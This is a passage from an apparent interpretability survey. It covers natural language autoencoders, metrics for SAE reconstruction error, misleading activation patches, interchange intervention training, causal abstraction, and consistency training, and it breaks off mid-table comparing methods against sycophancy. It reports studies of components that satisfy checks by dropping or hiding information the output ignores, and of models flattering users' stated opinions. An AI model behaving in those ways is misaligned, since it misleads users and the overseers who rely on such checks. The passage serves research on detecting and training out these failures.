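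The result for Haiku is the best evidence that text can stand in for a state. Everything in the new state except its length came from the description, and the model used that state to choose a rhyme. The result for Opus is hard to interpret. The plan may be in another layer or spread over several positions, or the reconstruction may have been too poor. Attention in later layers could also have retrieved the original plan from other positions, since the replacement affected only one.

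Both results concern the rhyme, which is part of the output, so they don't show whether the downstream activations resembled those of a model that had planned "mouse" by itself. To test this, researchers could insert reconstructions from unedited descriptions and measure the KL divergence and the later states, as Braun and colleagues did with SAEs. Follow-up work on NLAs has focused on whether the descriptions are true and on steering. Hao's *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a "natural language transcoder" that would explain in words how a model gets from one layer's output to a later layer's. This would bring a later state into the method, but the proposal is still early.

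A complete replacement would also need a description for every token position. For a 1,000-token prompt, that could take half a million tokens of text, far more than anyone could read and edit while the model is paused. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* shortens the text by describing the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations. The reconstructor then recovers only that average, so the model would still lack the individual states that attention uses.

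### Making the states easier to describe

Dingeto also trained the language model to move its states closer to their reconstructions, so that translation would preserve them better. In small models with artificial data, this erased facts that probes could previously read, at every strength Dingeto tried, while the model predicted text as well as before. The distance shrank because the model stopped representing what the reconstructions left out. An internal consistency loss with fixed targets from the original model would have penalised this damage, which an output loss would not have revealed.

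Dingeto had more success training the model so that small linear classifiers could read chosen facts from its states, with the correct answers supplied from outside. In the artificial scenes, new NLAs then reported those facts correctly almost every time and developed no codes. On Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text, 44–46% of the NLAs' claims about the chosen content were true, compared with almost none without the classifiers. The trainer has to choose the facts in advance, so this method can't protect knowledge the trainer didn't think to include.

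## How should closeness be measured, and when does it mislead?

When Dingeto trained small models to move their states closer to the reconstructions, the distance shrank because the models had stopped representing some facts. Other measures of closeness also have weaknesses. Researchers often check these measures by patching a state and measuring the change in the output, but this check can mislead too.

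### Four measures

The internal consistency loss uses squared distance, which weights every direction equally. Its size also depends on the magnitude of the state vectors, so the same error can be large at one layer and negligible at another.

Cosine distance,

$$1-\frac{\hat h\cdot h}{\|\hat h\|\,\|h\|},$$

depends only on the angle between two states. A copy that points the right way but has a tenth of the right length gets a perfect score of zero. This measure would therefore miss the short copies that the output-only SAEs of Braun and colleagues made.

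The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is easier to compare between layers, because it allows for the natural spread of the states. However, one direction can account for most of that spread. Language models produce "massive activations", extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. In the middle layers of ten models, Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 70–99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. If $w_1$ is that direction's share and an SAE copies it almost perfectly, then the FVE for all the other directions follows from

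$$1-\mathrm{FVE}_{\text{other}} \approx \frac{1-\mathrm{FVE}}{1-w_1}.$$

Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B had an FVE of 0.9996 but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Leaving out the first token, where massive activations often occur, doesn't always help. It lowered the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the SAE's output worked better. In the models with this problem, inserting the new SAEs harmed predictions by up to 44% less.

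A trainer can also compare attention patterns between two runs using the KL divergence, since the weights that an attention head gives to different positions add up to 1. This measures where the model gets information from, but not what the information is. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, copied whole states from one prompt to another at 18,221 places in six small models. When they kept all later attention patterns as they were before the copying, the copied states still had 90% of their total effect on the output. The divergence between those later patterns was zero, so it would have missed that effect.

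### Equal errors with unequal effects

A tiny network from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, makes it easy to compare these measures. It turns an input $x$ into the state $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$ and then computes

$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\,h_2 + h_3,$$

so the output equals the input. The value of $h_1$ has no effect on the output. The value of $h_2$ is always zero in normal use, but would affect the output if something changed it.

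Suppose the inputs 0, 3 and 6 occur equally often, and three faulty components each alter the state in a different way. The table gives the distances and the output for input 3, and the FVE over all three inputs.

| Fault | State, instead of (3, 0, 3) | Squared distance | Cosine distance | FVE | Output, instead of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 to $h_1$ | (4, 0, 3) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 3 |
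| Adds 1 to $h_2$ | (3, 1, 3) | 1 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 5 |
| Halves the state | (1.5, 0, 1.5) | 4.5 | 0 | 0.38 | 1.5 |

Adding 1 to $h_1$ or to $h_2$ gives the same squared distance and the same FVE, but only the change to $h_2$ affects the output. The halved state has a cosine distance of zero but leads to the wrong answer. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* proves a related result for SAEs. Two copies can have the same squared error and use the same number of features, yet each can preserve some information better than the other.

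One remedy is to weight each direction by its effect on the output. For a small error $\delta = \hat h - h$, Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, uses the approximation

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y\,\|\,\hat y) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} G\,\delta,$$

where the matrix $G$ describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction at that layer. In 99 tests with small changes to 11 models, the actual divergence was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the prediction. Predictions based on $G$ become less accurate as the changes grow. Picozzi also removed individual SAE features from the states of Pythia-410M. The weighted distance ranked the removals by their effect on the output almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.997), while the strength of the removed feature did somewhat worse (0.896).

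Picozzi objects more broadly that plain distance depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Someone could stretch a layer's states in one direction and adjust the later layers to undo the stretching. The model would behave exactly as before, but the distances between its states would change. But a distance of zero would stay zero, so this objection applies only to imperfect matches.

For small errors, though, the weighted distance is an output loss. It gives no weight to $h_1$ in the tiny network, or to the diamond's location in the earlier example, because the output doesn't depend on either. A trainer who wants to preserve knowledge that doesn't affect the output also has to use a plain distance.

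### SAE errors and random errors

In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing GPT-2's states with SAE copies changed its predictions much more than moving the states the same distance in random directions. This puzzled researchers because it suggested that the SAEs' errors were unusually harmful for their size.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result but showed that much of the gap depended on the kind of random error. Real states vary far more along some directions than along others, while Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction. Lee and Heimersheim made more realistic errors in three steps:

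1. Generate two random states with the same mean and covariance as GPT-2's real states.
2. Subtract one from the other to get a direction.
3. Move the original state in that direction by the length of the SAE's error.

At layer 6, these errors changed the predictions about as much as the SAE's errors did. The match was worse at some other layers, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

SAE errors aren't random, even if they are no more harmful than realistic random ones. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original state can predict about half of the error vector. This fits the finding in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* that a very small correction removes much of the damage to predictions. A component can therefore repeat the same kind of mistake on the same kind of input, which an average distance doesn't show.

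Lee and Heimersheim also tested the SAEs from Braun and colleagues. They moved states by varying amounts in the direction of each SAE's error. For local SAEs, the effect on predictions grew roughly as it did for realistic random errors. For the output-only and combined SAEs, the effect stayed low up to a distance of about 50 and then rose steeply. For comparison, two real states at that layer are about 82 apart on average.

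*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Daniel, 2024), a longer account of the same experiments, suggests that output-only SAEs get good predictions by using states outside the region where real ones lie. It leaves open how far this applies to the combined SAEs. Where this happens, a small effect on the output for a given distance isn't necessarily a good sign, since training on outputs may have moved the errors to where they don't show up in the output.

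### Patches that use a dormant route

Makelov and colleagues designed their tiny network to show how a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose the input is 1, so the state is (1, 0, 1), and a researcher wants the network to behave as if the input were 5. Copying $h_3$ from a run on 5 gives the right output, because the network uses $h_3$ to carry the input forward.

But the researcher could also copy only the part of the state that lies along the diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$. This produces the state (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2\times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch uses a difference in $h_1$, which the output ignores, to change $h_2$, which no real input changes. From the output alone, the network seems to store its input along the diagonal. Comparing the states would reveal the mistake, because the normal state for 5 is (5, 0, 5), at a squared distance of 24 from the patched one.

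The same thing can happen in GPT-2. If a sentence mentions Mary and John going to a shop and then continues "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should predict "Mary". Makelov and colleagues patched in states from sentences with the two names in the opposite order, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right name. They found the direction to patch using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to produce the desired change in the output.

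| What they patched in the MLP at layer 8 | Reduction in preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| The whole hidden state of the MLP | −8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% |
| The learned direction, minus the part that can't affect the MLP's output | 13.5% |

Patching the whole state slightly helped the model get the right answer, but patching one direction within it strongly pushed the model away from that answer. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that has no influence of its own. An MLP in GPT-2 has 3,072 hidden values but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the independent directions in its hidden state have no effect on later layers. Training can therefore easily find directions that combine a part with no effect and a part that changes the output. A direction learned in the residual stream kept most of its effect in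 a similar test, with a reduction of 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after it.

Tanyel and Ayvaz note that Wu and other researchers dispute this interpretation. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the tiny network, because rotating the coordinates of its state can make the diagonal look like the real route. But they argue that this objection is weaker for GPT-2, where the rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

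The comparison with the whole state avoids part of this dispute. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. In the tiny network, the change from 1 to 5 splits into parts along the first diagonal, the second diagonal and $h_3$, with effects of 4, −4 and 4, which total 4. The first diagonal looks important only because the patch leaves out the second, whose effect would cancel it.

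Copying a learned direction changed the output significantly more than copying the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 places the researchers tested. In one test on a movie review, copying the whole state at the verb moved the answer 9% as far as replacing the entire prompt, while copying the learned direction moved it 86% as far. The training objective was largely responsible for the learned directions' larger effect. Just before the output, directions trained to make the new answer as likely as possible typically moved the output 1.6 to 3 times as far as replacing the prompt. Directions trained instead to match the effect of replacing the prompt typically came within 3% of it.

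### Later layers that compensate

Patching can also make a part of the model look less important than it is, because backup heads may compensate for the change. Researchers call this self-repair, and Makelov and colleagues cite a demonstration of it by McGrath and others.

Suppose an attention head normally adds 1 to the residual stream in the direction that favours the right name, while a backup head in a later layer adds nothing. A faulty inserted component then stops the first head from working, and the backup adds 0.7, making up 70% of the loss, as in a measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite. The squared error in that direction is 1 after the first head but 0.09 after the backup. A trainer who compares only the last few layers would therefore mistake a serious fault for a minor one.

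Comparing states at every layer would show the error rising and then falling. A trainer could compare each head's contribution as well as the running total. The backup head's contribution would differ from normal by 0.7, showing that the model was now getting its answer differently.

### States the model never produces

A patched state can combine values that never occur together in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all the natural states for some category lie within a circle of radius 1. If a patch takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. They prove that the only convex shapes without this problem are boxes whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

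They then examined three common methods in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: adding an average difference between two groups of states, inserting an SAE, and distributed alignment search. For each method they calculated the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one cloud of points must move to match another. The altered states were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other.

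Such a difference is harmless for someone studying only the output if the later layers don't use it, but it may still invalidate a claim about a layer in between. Such a difference can also activate a part of the network that is inactive on every natural input. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which adding the average difference between categories A and B changes the answer from B to A as intended, but in one case only by activating a unit that no natural example of A activates.

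The same patched state can then cause errors in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, another number represents the context. The patched network answers A when this number is 0.7 but C when it is 0.9, although natural examples of A would still lead to A. Tests run only at 0.7 would miss the error. A language model with a summary inserted into it could fail in the same way, answering the test prompts well but giving a strange answer much later in the conversation.

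To keep patched states natural, Grant and colleagues add a loss with its own target. They collect natural states that have the properties the patched state should have, and average them to get $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$, the "counterfactual latent" vector. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}} = \tfrac12\|\hat h-h_{\mathrm{CL}}\|^2-\tfrac12\,\frac{\hat h\cdot h_{\mathrm{CL}}}{\|\hat h\|\,\|h_{\mathrm{CL}}\|}.$$

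In a 7-billion-parameter model, adding this loss with a small weight made the patched states more natural without making the patches less accurate. In an artificial task, a version of the loss used alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. The learned directions also worked better on categories outside the training data. Grant and colleagues warn that a hidden route may still be active even when the distance is smaller. The average of several natural states may also be unlike any of them.

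This kind of target could be useful for human corrections. If a person changes "the diamond is safe" to "the diamond is gone", the original run no longer provides the right states for comparison, but a trainer could use the average state from other runs in which the diamond was gone. When the original run is the right reference, comparing clouds of states is too lenient, because a component could produce exactly the right cloud while giving each input the state that belongs to another input.

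### What a careful measurement reports

Distances are most informative when researchers report them separately for each layer and token position, with the first token on its own because of its massive activations. They also need a natural scale, such as the average distance between two real states at the same layer. At layer 6 of GPT-2, an error of length 20 is about a quarter of that average. Researchers should report the largest errors separately, since an average can hide a few tampered cases.

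The effect on the output then needs a baseline, such as the effect of random errors with the same length as the component's errors and the same covariance as real states. If the component's errors change the output much more than the random ones do, they probably damage something the model uses. If they change it much less, the component may have learned to make errors that the output doesn't depend on, and the later states need closer inspection.

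Grant and colleagues recommend repeating output tests in different contexts. These tests should also cover later tokens, not just the next one. When a patch copies only part of a state, copying the whole state at the same place shows how much of the result could come from the patching method.

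## Can a model be trained to respond correctly when its states are swapped?

When a person corrects a summary, the reference states in an internal consistency loss are no longer the right ones. Interchange intervention training (IIT) avoids this problem by specifying what the model should answer after the change, instead of what its states should be. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. The trainer writes down the steps of a simple solution to the task, assigns them to parts of the network, and trains the network to give the answers those steps would produce when states are swapped.

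### Adding three digits

Suppose a network has to add three digits, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the trainer wants it to work out $S = a + b$ first and then add $c$. These two steps form a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. The trainer assigns $S$ to one part of the network's state, $h_1$. A training step then goes like this:

1. Run the network on a source input, such as 4, 5 and 6, and save $h_1$.
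2. Run it on a base input, such as 1, 2 and 3, but overwrite $h_1$ with the saved value.
3. Make the same swap in the causal model. $S$ is 9 in the source and $c$ is 3 in the base, so the answer should be 12.
4. Adjust the network's weights to bring its answer closer to 12.

The two inputs add up to 15 and 6. To answer 12, the network has to combine the first sum from one input with the last digit of the other.

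Write $C_{S\leftarrow x'}(x)$ for the causal model's answer to a base input $x$ when $S$ comes from a source input $x'$, and $N_{h_1\leftarrow x'}(x)$ for the network's answer after the matching swap. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IIT}} = \sum_{x,\,x'} \mathrm{Loss}\big(C_{S\leftarrow x'}(x),\; N_{h_1\leftarrow x'}(x)\big).$$

The training signal passes back through both runs, because the source run produced the swapped part and the base run produced everything else.

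The three networks below all add correctly. The rest of each network's state is $h_2$.

| Network | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output | Answer to 1, 2, 3 | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $a+b$ | $c$ | $h_1+h_2$ | 6 | 12 |
| B | $a$ | $b+c$ | $h_1+h_2$ | 6 | 9 |
| C | $10(a+b)$ | $c$ | $h_1/10+h_2$ | 6 | 12 |

Network B has no error for ordinary training to correct, but IIT penalises it for answering 9 instead of 12 after the swap. Network C passes even though its $h_1$ for the base input is 30 and network A's is 3, because IIT tests only how a state affects the output. With A as the reference, an internal consistency loss would count that difference as a squared error of 729.

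But it still compares only answers, so it can't protect information that the causal model's answer doesn't depend on. In the earlier example of the guarded diamond, a network that had dropped the diamond's location would still match the causal model's answer after every swap. The trainer could add an output that depends on the location, such as the answer to "Is the diamond gone?", but would then need correct answers to train that output.

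### What zero loss guarantees

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that decides whether two statements are both true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2,$$

and answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1. This gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. The causal model assigns the first statement to $h_1$ and the second to $h_2$.

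If we replace $h_1$ for the base input (false, true) with its value from the source input (true, false), both statements become true in the causal model, so the answer should be "true". In the network, however, $h_1 + h_2$ is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, and the answer is "false". No ordinary input produces this combination, so ordinary examples don't test it. The network gets 6 of the 32 possible swaps wrong, for an interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy, of 81.25%. After a single IIT update slightly changed its weights, it got all 32 right.

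If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. Swapping the variable then has the same effect in both, so a person can use the causal model to predict how the network will respond. The loss doesn't have to reach zero for this. The tiny network still had some loss after the update, but all its answers were right.

Three digits give 1,000 inputs, so a program can check all million ordered pairs. For images or text, researchers have to sample pairs and may miss rare failures. The proof also covers swapping only one variable at a time, so a network that responds correctly to each swap could still respond wrongly when two variables are swapped at once.

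Models also pass some swap tests much more easily than others. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains GPT-2 further to concentrate the circuit that chooses which of two people in a sentence receives something. Swapping the attention heads that write the chosen name produced the predicted answer 99.5% of the time, with or without the extra training. Swapping heads that carry an intermediate step did so 93.0% of the time with the training and 64.5% without it. Swapping a variable close to the output can therefore give a high score even when the earlier steps don't follow the causal model.

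### New combinations of familiar parts

In their first experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained an image network on grids of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determines which of the other three the network should report. A digit from 0 to 3 means the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. The test images had certain digits in places where they never appeared in training, such as a 1 at the top right.

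The researchers assigned each of the four digits to its own quadrant of an early layer. They swapped states between matching quadrants and between different ones. They compared IIT with data augmentation, which swaps quadrants of the images themselves, and with multi-task training, in which small classifiers learn to read each digit from its quadrant of the layer.

| Training | Correct answers on test images | Swap accuracy on test images |
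|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Multi-task | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Data augmentation | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| IIT | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| IIT and multi-task | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| IIT without swaps between different quadrants | 0.1% | 16.9% |

Multi-task training made the digits readable but didn't help the network use them in new combinations. The last row suggests that IIT worked here partly because it supplied examples missing from the training data. A swap between quadrants can put the state for a 1 at the top right, where no training image had a 1. This would also explain why data augmentation did nearly as well.

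The two methods differed more clearly in an experiment where researchers trained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The causal model's one intermediate variable was the relation between the two sentences' verb phrases. IIT brought both accuracy and swap accuracy close to 100% when the researchers assigned this variable to layer 6 or later. Data augmentation also led to perfect answers, but its swap accuracy was very low, which means the model didn't compute its answers through the assigned state.

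Swap accuracy is what IIT trains, so a high score isn't independent evidence that the method helps. Better answers to new kinds of input are stronger evidence, and there the results varied. In a third task, a model had to turn commands such as "walk to the small cylinder" into movements on a grid:

| Training | New colour combinations | New size combinations | New direction | Longer routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
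| Standard | 56.0% | 41.7% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| Multi-task | 76.9% | 39.5% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| IIT | 74.1% | 65.7% | 0.3% | 10.2% |
| IIT and multi-task | 80.4% | 74.8% | 14.7% | 25.8% |

On the two hardest tests, IIT alone made little difference. Results also depended on where the researchers placed the variables. In the image task, layers near the output didn't work, and each quadrant of the layer had to lie directly above its own digit.

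### Parts that should make no difference

IIT never swaps a part that the trainer hasn't assigned to a variable. Suppose network A had two more parts, one holding $a$ and the other $-a$, and added both to its output. They would cancel in every ordinary run and in every swap of $h_1$, so the loss would still be zero. But replacing only the part holding $a$ with its value from the source would change the answer for inputs 1, 2 and 3 from 6 to 9.

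Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, fill this gap with strict IIT. It also swaps unassigned parts and trains the network to keep its original answer. If $u$ is an unassigned part and $y_x$ is the correct answer to the base input, the extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{strict}} = \sum_{x,\,x'} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_x,\; N_{u\leftarrow x'}(x)\big).$$

Their causal models came from Tracr, a tool that converts short programs directly into transformer weights. They trained new transformers to follow 16 of these programs, with the extra loss (strict IIT) and without it (ordinary IIT), until every assigned swap in the validation data gave the right answer. Parts outside the intended circuit still often changed the answer under ordinary IIT but had little or no effect under strict IIT.

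When Gupta and colleagues replaced parts of the transformers with their average values, only the intended parts mattered, as in training, but other parts also mattered when the replacement values were zeros. Researchers widely regard zeros as an unreliable test, because a part may never output zero in normal use. But a state rebuilt from a summary may also be unlike any state in the training swaps, so a model that responds well to swaps may not respond well to rebuilt states. The transformers were also very small, and each performed only one task.

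### A simulator as the causal model

In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, Esponera and Cinà (2025) tried IIT on a medical problem. Their causal model was an FDA-approved simulator of blood sugar in type 1 diabetes. They built a network with 13 modules, one for each variable in the simulator, and trained it to predict a patient's blood sugar 30, 45, 60 and 120 minutes after breakfast. They used data from 160 virtual patients for training, 40 for validation and 30 for testing.

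The simulator moves forward in small time steps, but the network predicts the result in one step. This created two loops between variables, which the researchers broke by removing some terms from the equations. With this amended simulator, IIT gave lower average errors than standard training at all four times, but the ranges of results overlapped and the sample was too small for a test of statistical significance. With the original equations, none of the four network designs improved on every measure at every time.

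Because each swap targets one variable, Esponera and Cinà could also use the swap loss to see which parts of the simulator the network had learned least well. These were the amounts of glucose in the blood, in the tissues and under the skin. In a model with a human summary, a similar breakdown could show which statements in the summary the model responds to incorrectly.

Esponera and Cinà warn that if the causal model is wrong, the network will learn the wrong structure from IIT. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out a more basic limitation, which is that someone has to supply a causal model. This is feasible for addition, but nobody has a causal model for most of what a language model does.

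### Explanations of a frozen classifier

One way round this is to use another neural network as the causal model. Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, do this to explain classifiers that take both images and text, such as one that decides whether a meme is offensive. The classifier stays frozen, and its last few layers, called the head, turn an internal state into a decision. The researchers train an explainer around it:

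1. GPT-2 receives the classifier's internal state and generates an explanation. It learns the style from explanations that people wrote.
2. Another module adds up GPT-2's output scores over the length of the explanation and converts the total into a new state.
3. A second head, with the same design as the original, makes a decision from the new state.
4. The program swaps the same randomly chosen 20% of neurons in both heads, using values from another input, and penalises any difference between their decisions.

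Training also pushes the two heads to make the same decisions when nothing is swapped, and to have the same weights. In most cases, adding the swap and weight losses improved both the explainer's agreement with the classifier and its score on a faithfulness measure.

This is close to a model that continues from a written summary, but instead of the written words, the second head receives a summary of GPT-2's scores for every token in the vocabulary, including tokens that never appear in the explanation. Those scores could encode the reason for a decision even when the explanation gives a different one. The swaps also happen inside the two heads, so they don't test whether changing the explanation would change the decision. A natural language autoencoder has a stricter bottleneck, because its reconstructor receives only the text.

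Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that the explainer is a causal abstraction of the classifier, but the proof requires the new state to be identical to the original. In practice, training can only make the two states close to each other.

### Could almost any network pass?

In the methods described so far, the trainer decides in advance which part of the network stands for which variable. Researchers who study a finished model don't know where it represents a variable, so they train a map to find it. Distributed alignment search usually learns a rotation $\phi$ of the state, swaps a few coordinates of the rotated state, and rotates the result back. Some researchers use more flexible maps, as in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026).

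Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that swap tests become meaningless if the map can be anything. Under their assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always lead to different states, that every layer has a state leading to each possible answer, and that the network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm. If every input has its own state, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the state. For any swap, it can then look up what the algorithm would answer and return a state that leads to that answer. A network can therefore pass the test because the map carries out the algorithm, even if the network doesn't.

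They also trained such maps in practice, on the task of choosing which of two people receives something. The maps reached 100% swap accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps were nearly perfect only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress during training.

Sutter and colleagues note that their proof describes an extreme form of overfitting. Swap accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the maps' training data. However, the maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test set would not have revealed the overfitting.

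Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and keep the broad definition. They think a network can implement an algorithm in this minimal sense even if the algorithm isn't a good explanation of what the network does. A good explanation should also predict how the network will behave on new inputs. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, such as "both pairs match". If the child does this by comparing the relations, the skill should carry over from shapes and faces to arrows. An artificial map fitted to the shapes and faces gives no reason to expect that.

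This reply seems right, but it means swap accuracy on familiar data isn't enough. The objection is weaker against IIT with fixed assignments, because the network has to change to fit the causal model. It is stronger against a natural language autoencoder, because its two models together form a very flexible map and could compute the right response to a swap themselves.

### False variables in simple maps

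Restricting the map to linear functions blocks the theorem, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues show in *Parasite Features* (2026) that the problem remains. They invented a false rule of English in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, so that "the woman" would be followed by "are". The language model Pythia-1B has no reason to follow this rule. Yet using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they found a "variable" that made the model behave as if it followed the rule. The map had combined two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes masculine from feminine subjects and one that makes plural verbs more likely.

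The same thing happened with a variable that researchers had considered plausible. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might represent the fact that 7 + 4 carries a one. If so, swapping in the corresponding state from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The learned map could produce such changes, but when the researchers removed the two directions it used, the model still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with 99.1% before. Other parts of the model might have compensated, so this isn't conclusive. The researchers could also use information about carrying to shift answers by amounts other than 10, and those shifts have nothing to do with carrying.

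The illusions that Makelov and colleagues described rely on a direction that is inactive in normal use. Here, both directions can be active on ordinary inputs, so the swapped state may be one the model often reaches from other inputs, and a check for unnatural states could miss the problem.

Plotting the model's answers across the two directions did reveal it. For the real rule that plural subjects take plural verbs, moving a state from the singular group towards the plural group changed the verb. For the invented rule and for carrying, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answer.

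## How is consistency trained into a model's own weights?

Interchange intervention training needs someone to specify how the answer should change after a swap. Consistency training avoids this by altering the input in ways that shouldn't change the answer, then training the model to respond as it would have to the original input.

### Agreement between altered copies of an image

Researchers first used consistency regularization to train image classifiers with few labelled pictures. A cropped or recoloured photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so a network can learn to put the original and the altered copy in the same class even if nobody has labelled them. In FixMatch, a widely used version, the network classifies a lightly altered copy of an unlabelled image. If it gives one class a high enough probability, that class becomes the training label for a heavily altered copy of the same image.

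FixMatch compares only the network's answers. *Feature Space Renormalization for Semi-supervised Learning* (2023) argues that this ignores the information in the features, the activations just before the final classification. Fan, Kukleva and Schiele (2021), in *Revisiting Consistency Regularization for Semi-Supervised Learning*, tested what happens when training also changes the distance between the two copies' features. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, with four labelled examples per class. With consistent answers alone, the network got 48.89% of test images wrong. Adding a loss on the features gave these error rates:

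| Measure of distance | Features pulled together | Features pushed apart |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 46.98% | 45.52% |
| L2 (straight-line) | 48.74% | 46.22% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 47.48% | 46.46% |

Making the features more alike did no harm, but it helped less than making them more different. All the results come from one choice of labelled images, so the smallest differences mean little.

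Fan and colleagues suspect that pulling features together makes the network ignore details such as an object's rotation or position. To check, they trained a linear classifier to tell from the features whether an image had been heavily or lightly altered. Its error rate was 0.27% when training had pushed the features apart and 46.18%, close to guessing, when training had pulled them together.

### How matching states can collapse

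If training minimises only the distance between the states for two copies of an input, $\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|^2$, a network can reach zero loss by producing the same state for every input, without learning anything. Researchers call this representation collapse. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the labelled pictures prevent collapse because a network can't classify them from a constant state. Training without labels needs another way to prevent it.

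Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, deliberately caused a collapse by removing a stop-gradient from training. Their network processed two altered copies of each photograph, and a small extra network, the predictor, was trained to predict one copy's state from the other's. Training with a stop-gradient treats the state being predicted as a constant when adjusting the weights. A linear classifier could then sort photographs into 1,000 classes from the learned states with 67.7% accuracy. Without the stop-gradient, the loss quickly reached its lowest possible value, the states became the same for every photograph, and accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as guessing. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small networks trained on handwritten digits, where a stop-gradient kept the loss higher but prevented collapse.

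A stop-gradient isn't enough by itself. When Chen and He kept it but removed the predictor, accuracy was again 0.1%. Their loss treated each copy in turn as the constant:

$$\tfrac12 D\big(z_1, \mathrm{sg}(z_2)\big)+\tfrac12 D\big(z_2, \mathrm{sg}(z_1)\big),$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two states, $D$ is the distance and $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient. The first term adjusts the weights through $z_1$ and the second through $z_2$. Together they give half the ordinary gradient of $D(z_1,z_2)$, so training heads for the same collapse in smaller steps. A version with only one of the two terms failed as well. The stop-gradient holds the target still for a single step, and the program then recomputes it from the new weights.

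Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, compared different sources for the target, again with a predictor and the same 1,000 classes:

| Source of the target states | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| An untrained network that never changes | 18.8% |
| A slow-moving average of the trained network's weights | 72.5% |
| The trained network's current weights | 0.3% |

A fixed target rules out collapse. If the target is 1 for one image and −1 for another, a constant state can't match both, and its mean squared error is at least 1. The fixed target here was poor, since the untrained network's own states gave an accuracy of only 1.4%. With a moving average, the target can improve during training, but it protects less well against collapse. Without the predictor, accuracy fell to 0.2% even with the moving average.

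Training an existing language model to be consistent is easier because its states are already useful. The trainer can freeze a copy of the model and use the copy's states as the target throughout training.

### One question with and without an opinion

In an example from Irpan and colleagues, the clean prompt asks what 2+2 is and offers the options (A) 5 and (B) 4. The wrapped prompt puts a sentence in front: "I like answer A, but what do you think?" A sycophantic model, one that adapts its answers to the user's opinions, answers B to the first prompt and A to the second. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which James Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, and activation consistency training (ACT) both try to remove this difference:

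| Step | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| The initial model processes the clean prompt | The program saves its answer, "B" | The program saves its states at every layer |
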